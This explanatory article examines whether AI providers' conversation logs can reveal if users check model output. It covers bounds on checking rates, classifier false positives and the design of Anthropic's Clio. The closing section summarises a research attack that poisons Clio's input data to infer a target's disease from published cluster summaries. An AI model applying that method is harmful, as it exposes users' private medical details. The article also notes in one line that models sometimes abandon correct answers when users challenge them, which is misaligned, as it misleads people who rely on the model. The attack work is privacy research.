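# What AI Providers' Usage Logs Can and Cannot Show About Whether People Check the Output

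## What a provider's log records and where it ends

Companies that run AI models keep records of how people use them. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, both sample these records and publish studies of what people ask for and how much of it is for work. A single study can cover a quarter of a million conversations. The records mostly can't be used to find out whether people check a model's output before relying on it, because they usually end when the conversation does, and a good deal of checking happens afterwards and somewhere else.

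The provider is the company that runs the model. Its usage log holds prompts, responses, times, account data and, in products where the model acts as an agent, the model's actions. A transcript is the text of one conversation or session within that log. People reach a model through different surfaces, which include chat windows, desktop agents, coding agents and programming interfaces (APIs) that let a company's own software send requests to the model. Downstream checking is whatever a person or organisation does after a response to find out whether it is right before relying on it. Visible scrutiny is the part that appears in the transcript, such as a user asking for evidence or disputing an answer. The transcript does not record outside checks, such as reading a source, running code elsewhere or asking a colleague.

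### One market summary, from prompt to consequence

Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm needs a one-page summary of the German market for electric bikes. She pastes her notes into a chatbot and asks for a draft. The log records her notes, her request, the time she sent it and the model's draft. Her reading of the draft appears only as a gap before her next message, and a lunch break would leave the same gap. A growth figure of 14% seems high to her, so she asks the model where it came from. The log records that question and the model's reply.

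Then she copies the text into a document, and the provider has no record of what happens next. She opens the trade association's annual report, finds that the 14% figure is from an earlier year and corrects it. Her manager rewrites the conclusion and approves the page. She emails it to the client, who uses it to decide whether to open a warehouse. Months later the client may discover that another number was wrong, or may never find out. The analyst could go back to the chat and tell the model about its mistake, which would put the correction in the log, but she has little reason to.

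A colleague who got the same draft and went straight to the association's report, without asking the model anything, would leave the same transcript as someone who forwarded the draft unread.

Real conversation records can also contain plenty of advice and nothing about what it led to. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines 67 episodes in which a person sought advice about buying something. In 52 of them, the assistant offered options, places to buy or conditional preferences. Only 18 contain a later message from the user about the same purchase, and no user said outright that they had bought the item or given up on it. Counting all later messages, including those on other subjects, would have inflated the figure of 18 by 27.8%. The sample is small and selected, so it can't show how often buyers report back in general.

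*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It analyzes 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, using Clio, an Anthropic tool in which a model labels each conversation. The label "direct use" covers output that the user copied or used without modification, and its share falls from 21% on the lowest-stakes tasks to 13% on the highest. But the model labels only the text of the conversation, and users copy and use the output outside it. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that true unmodified use is probably lower, because users may edit the output after the session ends. The labels can also miss unchecked use, because a user who spends ten turns reworking a contract with the model counts as actively engaged but may still paste the final version into an email without reading it.

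### Transcripts and telemetry

Besides text, chat products can log events such as a click on the copy button, a file download or a thumbs up. Records of these events are called product telemetry. A copy click would suggest that the analyst's draft left the chat window, which the transcript alone can't establish, but it wouldn't show whether she read the draft first. A thumbs up is even harder to interpret, since a user can give one to a fluent answer before checking any of it.

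A provider can log how much people use a system without keeping the text of their conversations. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for AI agents in scientific work that always collects usage metrics, such as token counts (a measure of how much text the model processes), sessions and messages per user. It stores ratings whenever a user clicks one. It keeps the text of prompts and responses only for users who have opted in, and if the software can't read a user's setting, it treats this as a refusal. The operator of such a system could know that a scientist sent forty messages and disliked three replies without having any of the text. This is only one research platform, and its practices don't show what the large providers collect.

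Published studies of AI use rely mainly on transcripts. For the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) produced its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. Shao and colleagues list 17 labels and scores for each conversation, along with its language, model version and number of turns, but no copy clicks, downloads or ratings. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic's Index report on the spring of 2026 adds some telemetry, including token counts and minutes of active use, but these measure the effort that went into a session, not what people did with the result.

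In that spring report, Anthropic also found that 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its desktop agent, produced an "artifact". It describes artifacts as the outputs people take away from their sessions, but its working definition is broader and covers the primary output Claude produces in a conversation, whether in the chat window or as a separate document. The most common type is an explanation. The 93% therefore counts what Claude made, including explanations the user may have closed after one line, and nobody observed whether users took any of it away. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that usage data "only carries so much information", and it ran a survey to learn more about what happens outside the session.

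### How far the log reaches on each surface

Had the analyst used a different product, the trail would have ended somewhere else.

| Surface | What reaches the provider | Where the record of the market summary ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Prompts, uploaded files, responses, follow-up questions | The analyst copies the draft out of the window |
| API | Requests from another company's software, and the responses | The response returns to that software, where any editing or approval takes place |
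| Coding agent | Prompts, responses and the agent's actions, such as file edits | The session closes, before any later human review |
| Assistant in office software | The request, whatever part of the file goes with it, and the response | The text lands in the file; later edits stay there unless a new request includes them |

On the API, the provider may not know that a person is involved. A consulting firm could build its own drafting tool on Claude and have managers approve each summary in it, and the firm's database would store those approvals. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also lists several tools that the model uses but that run in the customer's environment, including one for running commands and one for operating a computer. If the firm's software sends each draft back to the model for a second look, the provider receives that request but may have no easy way to connect it with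 the one that produced the draft.

A coding agent's log covers more than a chat log because it can include tests that the agent ran. Office assistants work closest to the finished document, but the published studies cover them least. Anthropic sells one, Claude for Excel, but its spring report gives no separate figures for it and groups usage into chat and Cowork, Claude Code (its coding agent) and the API.

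The surface also affects how much people type, which matters when looking for signs of checking in the text. In Anthropic's spring data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The Claude Code users may well have opened the file and edited it by hand, which needs no prompt, so we can't safely conclude that they published without reading.

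### Traffic that is missing altogether

Some conversations never enter the provider's log. Businesses can buy access to Claude and to OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock, a service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model's software into accounts that only AWS controls, and the companies that made the models have no access to the logs or to customers' prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps some traffic for up to 30 days to look for misuse, and does not share it with the model's maker. This covers all traffic to two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and flagged traffic to OpenAI's models outside the gpt-oss family. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Bedrock pass data to model providers, and certain models require it.

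Anthropic can still see some of the usage sold through cloud companies. It processes the data when customers use Claude in Microsoft Foundry or through Claude Platform on AWS, which is a separate product from Bedrock. On Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company processes the data. Anthropic's published API figures, however, include only traffic that comes to it directly.

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts or responses after returning the answer. Anthropic offers this to approved API customers and, according to its *Zero data retention*, to qualified business accounts on Claude Code, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. Even for these customers, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep usage statistics from Claude Code if the customer has left metrics logging on. Neither would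 help determine whether anyone checked a market summary.

The customers who want this arrangement differ from users in general. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's newest models while the company required their data to be stored for 30 days. Such organisations often require a second person to review a document before it goes out, so their staff may well check AI output more than other users do, but researchers can't sample their transcripts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement for the 30-day rule that lets customers store the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

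OpenAI's public figures have a similar gap, though this one comes from the choice of sample. They cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but not enterprise accounts or Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI notes that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use.

### Checks that people describe making elsewhere

Interviews can show what people do after they leave the chat window. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate student workers at a large US university between May and September 2025. All but one used large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Thirty-one described verifying answers by some means other than an LLM. One said they ask, see what comes back, then "go somewhere else to verify it". Thirty-two said they reword their prompts when an answer disappoints. Of these two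 habits, only the rewording would appear in a provider's log.

What people do after a failed check can be just as hard to find in a log. One student stopped using LLMs to look for research papers after discovering that the model kept inventing them. Her decision appears in the log only as an absence of further requests for papers.

Twelve of the 36 students compared one model's answer with another's, and one of them opens several models side by side. Each provider then receives what looks like an ordinary question, and the student compares the answers on their own screen. If our analyst had pasted Claude's draft into ChatGPT and asked for mistakes, OpenAI would have logged a request to review a text of unknown origin, and Anthropic would have logged no check.

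Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 data-visualisation practitioners in eight countries in September and October 2025. Their checks were more technical:

- eight looked over the result for visible errors
- five spot-checked individual data points
- five compared summary statistics, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source data
- four ran the code that the model had written
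- three went back to the raw data
- three asked the same model or a different one to check the work or run tests

Only the last of these has to pass through a model. A practitioner can do all the others in a spreadsheet or a code editor. Ten of the 18 said they share LLM output only after modifying or verifying it.

I would not infer a rate of checking from either study. Spivak and colleagues warn that their counts are not estimates of prevalence.

 

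Both samples are small, and both groups have professional training in checking evidence. The counts also show how many people mentioned a habit, not how often they follow it. One student in the study by Viana and colleagues accepted statistical code in which the model had included a function that generated the results the student expected. The mistake became apparent only when a graph stayed the same whatever data went in.

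People do check AI output in ways that a provider's log would miss, but the volume of this checking is unknown. The volume of delegated work is much easier to establish. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the conversations whose stakes they could assess involved consequential or high-stakes tasks, meaning work that affects outsiders, is hard to undo or has serious consequences if it goes wrong. There is no matching figure for how much of that work somebody checked. An employer deciding whether staff may send AI drafts to clients needs that missing figure at least as much as the 56%, because the risk from a doubling of delegated work depends heavily on whether checking doubles too.

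## Why the rate of checking cannot be calculated from transcripts

Collecting more transcripts or reading them more closely won't supply that missing figure. A little algebra shows why, and how much we can still learn from the transcripts.

### The formula and its bounds

Let v be the share of answers that meet visible scrutiny, and let q be the share of the remaining answers that somebody checks outside the conversation. An answer that gets both kinds of attention counts once, under v. Then:

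total checking = v + (1 − v)q

Researchers can estimate v from transcripts, but not q, because checks made outside the chat don't appear in them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareChat and WildChat, for visible scrutiny. They labelled users who carried on with an answer as "accepting", but note that some of them may have checked it privately.

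Since q can take any value from 0 to 1, total checking can be anything from v to 1. If v were 30%, for example, the total would be between 30% and 100%.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) covers the simplest case, a random sample with some outcomes missing, which Manski first analysed in 1989. Suppose a survey asks people whether they own a car, 80% reply, and half of those who reply say yes. Owners who replied make up 40% of the sample. The 20% who didn't reply could include no owners or be all owners, so the true rate of ownership is between 40% and 60%. The width of this interval equals the share of missing outcomes.

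For checking, the outcome is missing for every answer without visible scrutiny, so the interval has width 1 − v. In the car survey, the people who say no lower the upper bound from 100% to 60%. Transcripts can raise the lower bound, but they contain almost nothing equivalent to a no, apart from the occasional user who mentions pasting an answer unread. The upper bound therefore stays at or very near 100% however little scrutiny appears.

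A bigger sample doesn't help, because more data reduces sampling error but doesn't solve what Manski calls identification problems. A provider that correctly labelled every conversation it had ever stored would know v exactly but no more about q than before.

Researchers can get a single checking rate only by assuming a value for q. Treating the visible rate as the checking rate assumes that q is zero. Another standard assumption in survey work is that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Here that gives the absurd result that total checking is 100%, because every outcome the transcript reveals is a check. The assumption fails because whether the user checks affects whether researchers learn the outcome. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) states more generally that when an outcome affects its own chance of being missing, the data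 generally can't determine that chance.

Some assumptions can narrow the range of possible checking rates without fixing a single rate. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to start with what the data alone imply, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the interval. For instance, if v were 30% and other evidence put q between 20% and 60%, total checking would be between 44% and 72% (all figures are invented). Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

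Manski describes a technique that assumes several groups share the same rate, so that the true rate must lie inside every group's interval. In his example, the survival rates of three clinicians' patients lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. This does little for transcripts, because every group's interval ends at 100%. Combining chat users at 30% to 100% with coding users at 10% to 100% gives 30% to 100%, the same interval as for chat users alone. The assumption is also hard to believe when one group is writing birthday poems and another is drafting contracts.

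Even an interval this wide can rule out some claims. A v of 30% would refute the claim that nobody checks, as long as the visible acts count as checks. But the interval is of little use to an employer who has to decide how many reviewers to hire. The statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in the 1950s, but abandoned them because they often gave very conservative results.

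### When asking the model again does not count

Some requests counted as checking may not be checks. Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?", though they note that it can send the user back to the system that made the claim. One reason to count it is that a model sometimes catches its own mistake on a second pass. But the second answer may share the flaws of the first, and models can also abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it.

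*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers. A browser extension logged clicks, copying, pasting and switches to other windows, and the researchers compared the logs with the work people handed in. One pattern among the people who relied most heavily on the chatbot was to hesitate, ask a follow-up question and then adopt the false information anyway. Anyone coding the transcripts could easily have scored those questions as checking, which is a reason to be strict about what counts.

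If only some visible scrutiny counts as checking, the formula needs another unknown, r, the share of visibly scrutinised answers that are really checked. The total rate of checking is then vr + (1 − v)q, and its lower bound falls from v to vr. For example, if v is 30% and in a third of those cases the user asks "are you sure?" and does nothing more, the lower bound is 20%.

The floor could drop further, because r is also hard to determine from a transcript. A user who asks for a source has checked something only if they open it, and the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied contain no record of clicks on sources. Disputes are better evidence of checking. If the analyst from the consulting firm writes "the trade association says 11%", she has probably looked at the association's report, but she might be remembering the figure or guessing. If checking is defined strictly enough, the transcripts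 might not guarantee any floor.

### Why a fall in visible scrutiny may not be a fall in checking

Transcripts alone also cannot show whether total checking is rising or falling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that v falls from 30% to 20% over a year while q rises from 30% to 50%. Total checking rises from 51% to 60%. If q had stayed at 30%, the total would have fallen to 44%. In both cases, a provider looking only at transcripts would see visible checking fall by a third.

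A modest rise in q can reverse the conclusion. The share of answers that nobody checks is (1 − v)(1 − q). In the example, 1 − v grows from 0.7 to 0.8, so total checking falls only if q ends the year below about 39%. An analyst could report that checking fell unless outside checking rose by nine points or more.

The two rates could well move in opposite directions, because one kind of checking can replace the other. A user who can click through to a source has less reason to ask for one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of sources and explanations. According to *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it found that sources can help people reject wrong answers, and that both sources and explanations can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. So if a provider added good links to its answers, v might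 fall while its users became better at catching mistakes.

### Users come back with failures

People who run a model's code often paste error messages into the chat, but they have little reason to write back when the code works.

In an invented case, users test 60% of answers, 25% of the tests fail, and users return to report half of the failures. A message that shows a test then follows 7.5% of answers (60% × 25% × 50%). Users test another 52.5% of answers without leaving a trace in the transcripts, and these make up 57% of the answers that look untested.

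Very different behaviour could also produce the 7.5%. If users tested only 15% of answers, half of those tests failed, and every user whose test failed came back, the result would be the same.

The visible figure also depends on how good the model is. If a new model fails only 10% of tests, while users still test 60% of answers and report half of the failures in the chat, the share of answers with a visible test drops from 7.5% to 3%. Someone reading the logs could easily attribute that drop to users becoming careless rather than to the code working more often.

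Research on feedback in chat records is consistent with this. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports only nine cases of positive feedback in the first 300 hand-labelled conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which covers the public collections WildChat and LMSYS, finds that users' later messages often contain negative feedback but rarely positive feedback. This evidence is only suggestive, because users can complain about an answer they have read but not tested.

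### The last answer has no next message

Biswas and Lin judge each answer by the user's next message and exclude answers that have none. Any study that scores users' replies has the same gap, which can leave out the answer the user ends up using. Suppose an analyst asks for a draft, then a shorter version, then a new heading. She copies the third version into her document and leaves. A researcher can use her replies to score the first two answers, but she sent no reply to the third, which is the version that reaches the client.

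Many answers may be unscored. Biswas and Lin's pairs come from 98,007 conversations, and if each ended with an answer from the model, about one answer in six would have no score. Conversations with only one question and one answer are excluded altogether. The median analysed conversation on Perplexity, an AI search engine, had only one scored answer, so half of the answers in a typical conversation there may be unscored.

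Including answers that have no score lowers the guaranteed minimum again. If v is 30% among scored answers and a sixth of all answers have no score, the minimum across all answers is 25%. A user's silence after the last answer does not show satisfaction, because the user may have given up, gone to test the answer or asked a different model.

### Checking, independence, competence, detection and correction

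Suppose a provider somehow learned q. It would know how much checking happens but not how much good it does. Five claims are easy to confuse:

- somebody checked the answer
- the check was independent of the model that wrote it
- the check was competent
- the check found the error
- somebody corrected the error

If the analyst asks the chatbot whether 14% is right, she has checked, but not independently. If she opens the association's report but reads the table for the wrong year, her check is independent but not competent. She might read the right table carefully and still miss a mistake elsewhere on the page, or find the mistake and forget to fix it before she emails the client.

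The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows people dropping out between these stages. They had 180 people each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with advice from a chatbot. Two of the three replies broke a requirement displayed on the same screen, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences.

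| Share of faulty replies | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participant later reported noticing the specific error | 50% | 40% |
| Participant described the error in a written request for changes | 38% | 30% |

The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. The gap between noticing an error and writing a request matters more here, because a provider that saw only the written requests would undercount the errors people noticed. When people said they had noticed the error, they still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Zheng and colleagues asked about noticing only after explaining the errors, so hindsight may have inflated the reported rate of noticing.

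The study's design also shows how an independent check can miss an error. Participants could open the sources behind each paragraph, and those who got no preliminary questions did so for 46% of replies. But the faulty paragraphs matched their sources. The mistake was that the recommendation broke the user's own requirements, so someone who only compared the paragraph with its source would not have found it.

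More checking doesn't always bring more accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, with prepared chatbot answers that were wrong half the time. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw how uncertain the model was, in one version through a diagram that scored each step of its reasoning. The diagram cut the estimated rate of clicking on links from 55.7% to 31.8%, and of web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. Accuracy was 65.7% without the diagram and 64.6% with it, not a significant difference. Perhaps the diagram helped people catch errors they would otherwise have found by searching, or perhaps the questions were too hard for a quick search to help. Either way, the number of checks would have been a poor guide to how many people ended up with the right answer.

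### Could visible scrutiny serve as a proxy?

Visible scrutiny could still be a useful proxy for total checking if outside checking moved in a known and stable relation to it. A shop can estimate its number of visitors from its till receipts in the same way, as long as the share of visitors who buy something stays steady. If research established that q always equals v, for example, a v of 30% would mean total checking of 51%, and a fall in v to 20% would mean that total checking had fallen to 36%.

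This argument is reasonable, and the algebra doesn't rule it out. But it depends on the relation being stable, and the experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether it is.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the chatbot's preliminary questions led people to accept more replies unchanged (60% against 46%) and make fewer requests for changes. People also opened sources on fewer replies (37% against 46%), though that difference was not statistically significant. Visible and outside checking therefore seem to have fallen together, if both fell at all, as they would have to for visible checking to serve as a proxy. Zheng and colleagues cite results from Kim and colleagues that suggest the opposite, since sources gave people a way to check and made them less willing to ask. Whether visible and outside checks rise and fall together may depend on what changed in the product.

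Villavicencio and colleagues gave every group the same answers and found that changing only the display can greatly change how much people check outside the chat. Participants couldn't reply to the chatbot, though, so the experiment has no measure of scrutiny visible in a transcript to compare with the clicks.

To establish the proxy, researchers would need to measure v and q for the same people on the same tasks, separately for chat, coding agents and other surfaces. The measurements would have to include final answers. Researchers would also need to repeat them after a new model or a redesign, and test whether the earlier relation between v and q predicts the new q. A good fit within one month's data would not be enough, because the proxy is meant to track change.

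The relation between q and v wouldn't have to be perfect to show that total checking fell. In the invented case where q equals v, if v falls from 30% to 20%, q should also fall to 20%. Total checking would still have fallen if the true q were as high as 38%, 18 points above the prediction. But the error could be larger than that, since a single change of display in the medical experiment moved the rate of link clicks by 24 points.

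## How AI models turn conversations into statistics, and how far to trust them

Providers have to estimate v, the share of answers that users visibly scrutinise, which the algebra treats as known. There are too many conversations for people to read, so an AI model reads them and answers set questions about each one, and the provider publishes the totals. This method, called model-classified analysis, introduces its own errors, and the logs still miss any checks made outside the conversation. When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases.

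The best documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works and includes many of its prompts, so we can trace how it processes a conversation.

### From one transcript to a cluster

Suppose Anthropic's sample includes the consulting analyst's chat about the German market for electric bikes. Anthropic has drawn such samples in two ways. In the first, it picks whole conversations at random. In the second, it picks individual model outputs at random, keeps only the latest one picked from each conversation, and gives Clio the transcript up to that point. The second method is more likely to include long conversations than short ones, and it leaves out the user's reply to the chosen output, where a challenge to that output would appear.

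Clio first extracts attributes, called facets, from each conversation. A simple program can count the turns. For most other facets, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the transcript and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer can be at most two sentences long and may not include names or other proper nouns. For the analyst's chat, the answer might be that the user wanted a one-page market summary based on her notes. It might leave out her question about the 14% growth figure.

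A second model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for summaries that have similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k centre points among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, and adjusts the centres and assignments until the groups stop changing. There can be many thousands of groups. The analyst's chat would probably end up near other requests for market research.

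Next, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. At this stage it works only from the summaries, not the transcripts.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to a category, and renames each category to fit the clusters it now contains. The process repeats until there are few enough categories at the top. Staff can explore the result as a map or a tree and colour it by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish. Tamkin and colleagues estimate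 that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

Facets are more useful than clusters for estimating v. A researcher would ask the model a yes-or-no question about each transcript, whether the user disputed an answer, and count the yeses. The clusters would then break that count down by type of task.

### What the validation tested

For their main test of Clio, Tamkin and colleagues used 19,476 synthetic transcripts on topics fixed in advance. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and Claude divided these into narrower subjects, wrote requests in 15 languages and continued each conversation. Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

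Accuracy fell to 84% on a second test set about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected the labelling and the quality of the test data.

The main test was fairly easy because Clio had the list of correct categories when it made the final match. When it generated its own categories, it placed many questions about geopolitics in a group for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Claude had also written every transcript on an assigned subject, and real conversations change subject more often. A model may classify text from its own model family more easily than text from a hurried person, and this test can't separate that advantage from general skill.

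The researchers also checked real data. Raters compared Claude's summaries with 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. In a separate review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

I'd trust a map of topics made this way, but the typical summary error is more worrying for a study of checking. In long conversations that covered several subjects, Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and it could just as easily leave out a user's doubt about one figure.

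### Topics, acts and intentions

A model can usually identify a conversation's topic from the text, since someone who wants help with a tax return will mention tax. Scrutiny that appears in the text takes more interpretation to identify. An analyst who asks "Where does the 14% come from?" could be challenging the figure, or she might just need a footnote. Her intention is harder still to establish, and a check she makes outside the conversation leaves no text for the model to read. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine for certain what users intend and that it covers only conversations, not what people do as a result.

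A classifier that always gives an answer can hide this problem. Anthropic used Clio's screening step to find conversations about the 2024 US election, and the step's prompt allows only "Yes" or "No". If someone used it to check whether users had verified the answer, it would label every transcript one or the other. The "No" transcripts would come from both users who hadn't checked and users who had checked somewhere else.

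Allowing a model to decline to answer makes a big difference. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, had a model classify 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The model could answer "NA" when asked about the user's work role. For conversations about product images, nearly nine in ten ratings were NA, and without that option the model would have had to guess in all of those cases.

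Clio's published validation covers topics, summaries and a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Claude's harmfulness scores put 200 conversations in much the same order as human raters' scores did (a rank correlation of 0.84). But a rank correlation doesn't show how many of the conversations above a given cut-off belong there. Studies that count what users do, such as Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, need an error rate for each behaviour they count.

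### A classifier that is right 94% of the time

Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose users dispute an answer in 5% of conversations, and a model finds 80% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, the result would be:

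| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User disputed an answer | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| User did not | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The provider would report that users dispute answers in 8.75% of conversations, when the true figure is 5%. More than half of the flags (475 of 875) would be wrong. The model would still label 9,425 conversations correctly, which is 94%, the same as Clio's score on topics. A model that never flagged anything would score 95%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a behaviour is rare, because nearly all of it comes from correctly labelling conversations without that behaviour.

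Errors like these also make changes over time look smaller than they are. If the true rate halved to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 8.75% to 6.9%. If users stopped disputing answers altogether, the provider would still report 5%.

Comparisons between groups are at least as fragile. For example, people who write code and people who write essays might both dispute answers in 5% of conversations, and the model might catch 80% of the disputes in each group. If it also mistakes some pasted error messages for disputes, so that its false-positive rate is 8% for code and 5% for essays, the reported rates would be 11.6% and 8.75%. A reader might conclude from the gap of almost three points that programmers are more sceptical. Unequal recall distorts the comparison less when the behaviour is this rare. If recall were 60% for one group and 80% for the other, with equal false-positive rates,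 the gap would be one point.

There is some evidence that real errors bunch up in this way. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with Clio's harm scores, treating the scores as correct. By that standard, the classifiers had wrongly flagged clusters of conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Different classifiers produce Clio's facets, but a behaviour label could easily go wrong in the same way.

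Published differences are often small enough for this to matter. Tucker-Ray and colleagues rank countries by how often image requests specified the exact position of something. Malaysia is first at 32.2%, and the United States is tenth at 28.1%. The gap may be real, but a false-positive rate about six points higher in Malaysian conversations could also produce it.

A new labelling model can create a trend in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues say they plan to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models. In the example above, an upgrade that cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 3% would lower the reported rate from 8.75% to 6.85%, even if users behaved as before. A real halving of disputes would cause almost the same drop. A provider that changes models would need to run both versions on the same conversations before comparing one year with another.

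### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, correcting the total is easy:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, that is (8.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

People have to read a random sample of conversations to learn the error rates, and the sample has to be large if the behaviour is rare. A sample of 200, the size of Clio's summary review, would contain about ten disputes and 190 conversations without one. It would measure the false-positive rate only to within about three percentage points. Even if we knew recall exactly, the corrected rate could be anything from about 1% to 9%. Measuring the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point would take around 7,300 conversations without a dispute.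 The provider would need a separate sample for each group it wanted to compare, and new samples whenever it changed the model.

The 200 hand-read conversations would give about as good an estimate on their own: 5%, give or take three points. Combining them optimally with the model's labels narrows that margin only to about 2.5 points, however many million conversations the model has labelled. A more accurate classifier would help more, but someone would still have to read enough transcripts to show that it was more accurate.

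If a second AI model replaces the human readers and makes the same mistakes as the first, the two will agree on the wrong label, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This is a particular worry with Claude, which labels conversations that contain Claude's own answers. When the question is whether an answer was good, Claude is judging output from itself or a related model. I expect less bias when the question is what the user did, since the user wrote the relevant text. But a model that judges the original answer to be correct could still label a valid objection as a misunderstanding.

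### Clio's privacy layers and the test of them

People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their relatives, so a provider can't simply publish transcripts for others to check. Clio has four layers of protection:

- The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
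- The model that describes the clusters has the same instructions about private information.
- Another model audits the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* adds that employees cannot access raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. A separate version for safety work skips the size thresholds and the final audit. It can link results to accounts, and a few authorised staff can see those results.

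To test the privacy layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A 3, which counts as acceptable, means the details fit a few thousand people. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, this fell to about 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4. The paper describes this as an audit of 5,000 conversations, but its table of runs lists 25,000 for the privacy test.

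The result depends on the auditing model, which was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. About half of these were cluster descriptions with invented personal details added, so the test shows that the model is good at spotting details added to a description.

### The Cliopatra attack

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested the layers against a deliberate attack. They built a local copy of Anthropic's system rather than attacking the live one, and ran it on 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection plus a synthetic medical chat as the target. They repeated the attack for 100 targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease by adding conversations to the data and reading the published cluster descriptions.

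The attacker could recover the medical details in up to 65% of the target chats, and was nearly always right when naming a disease. The 65% figure comes from a copy running on Qwen, a family of open models. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of targets, but was right every time. Guessing from age, gender and the symptom alone would have been right for about 24% of those same targets.

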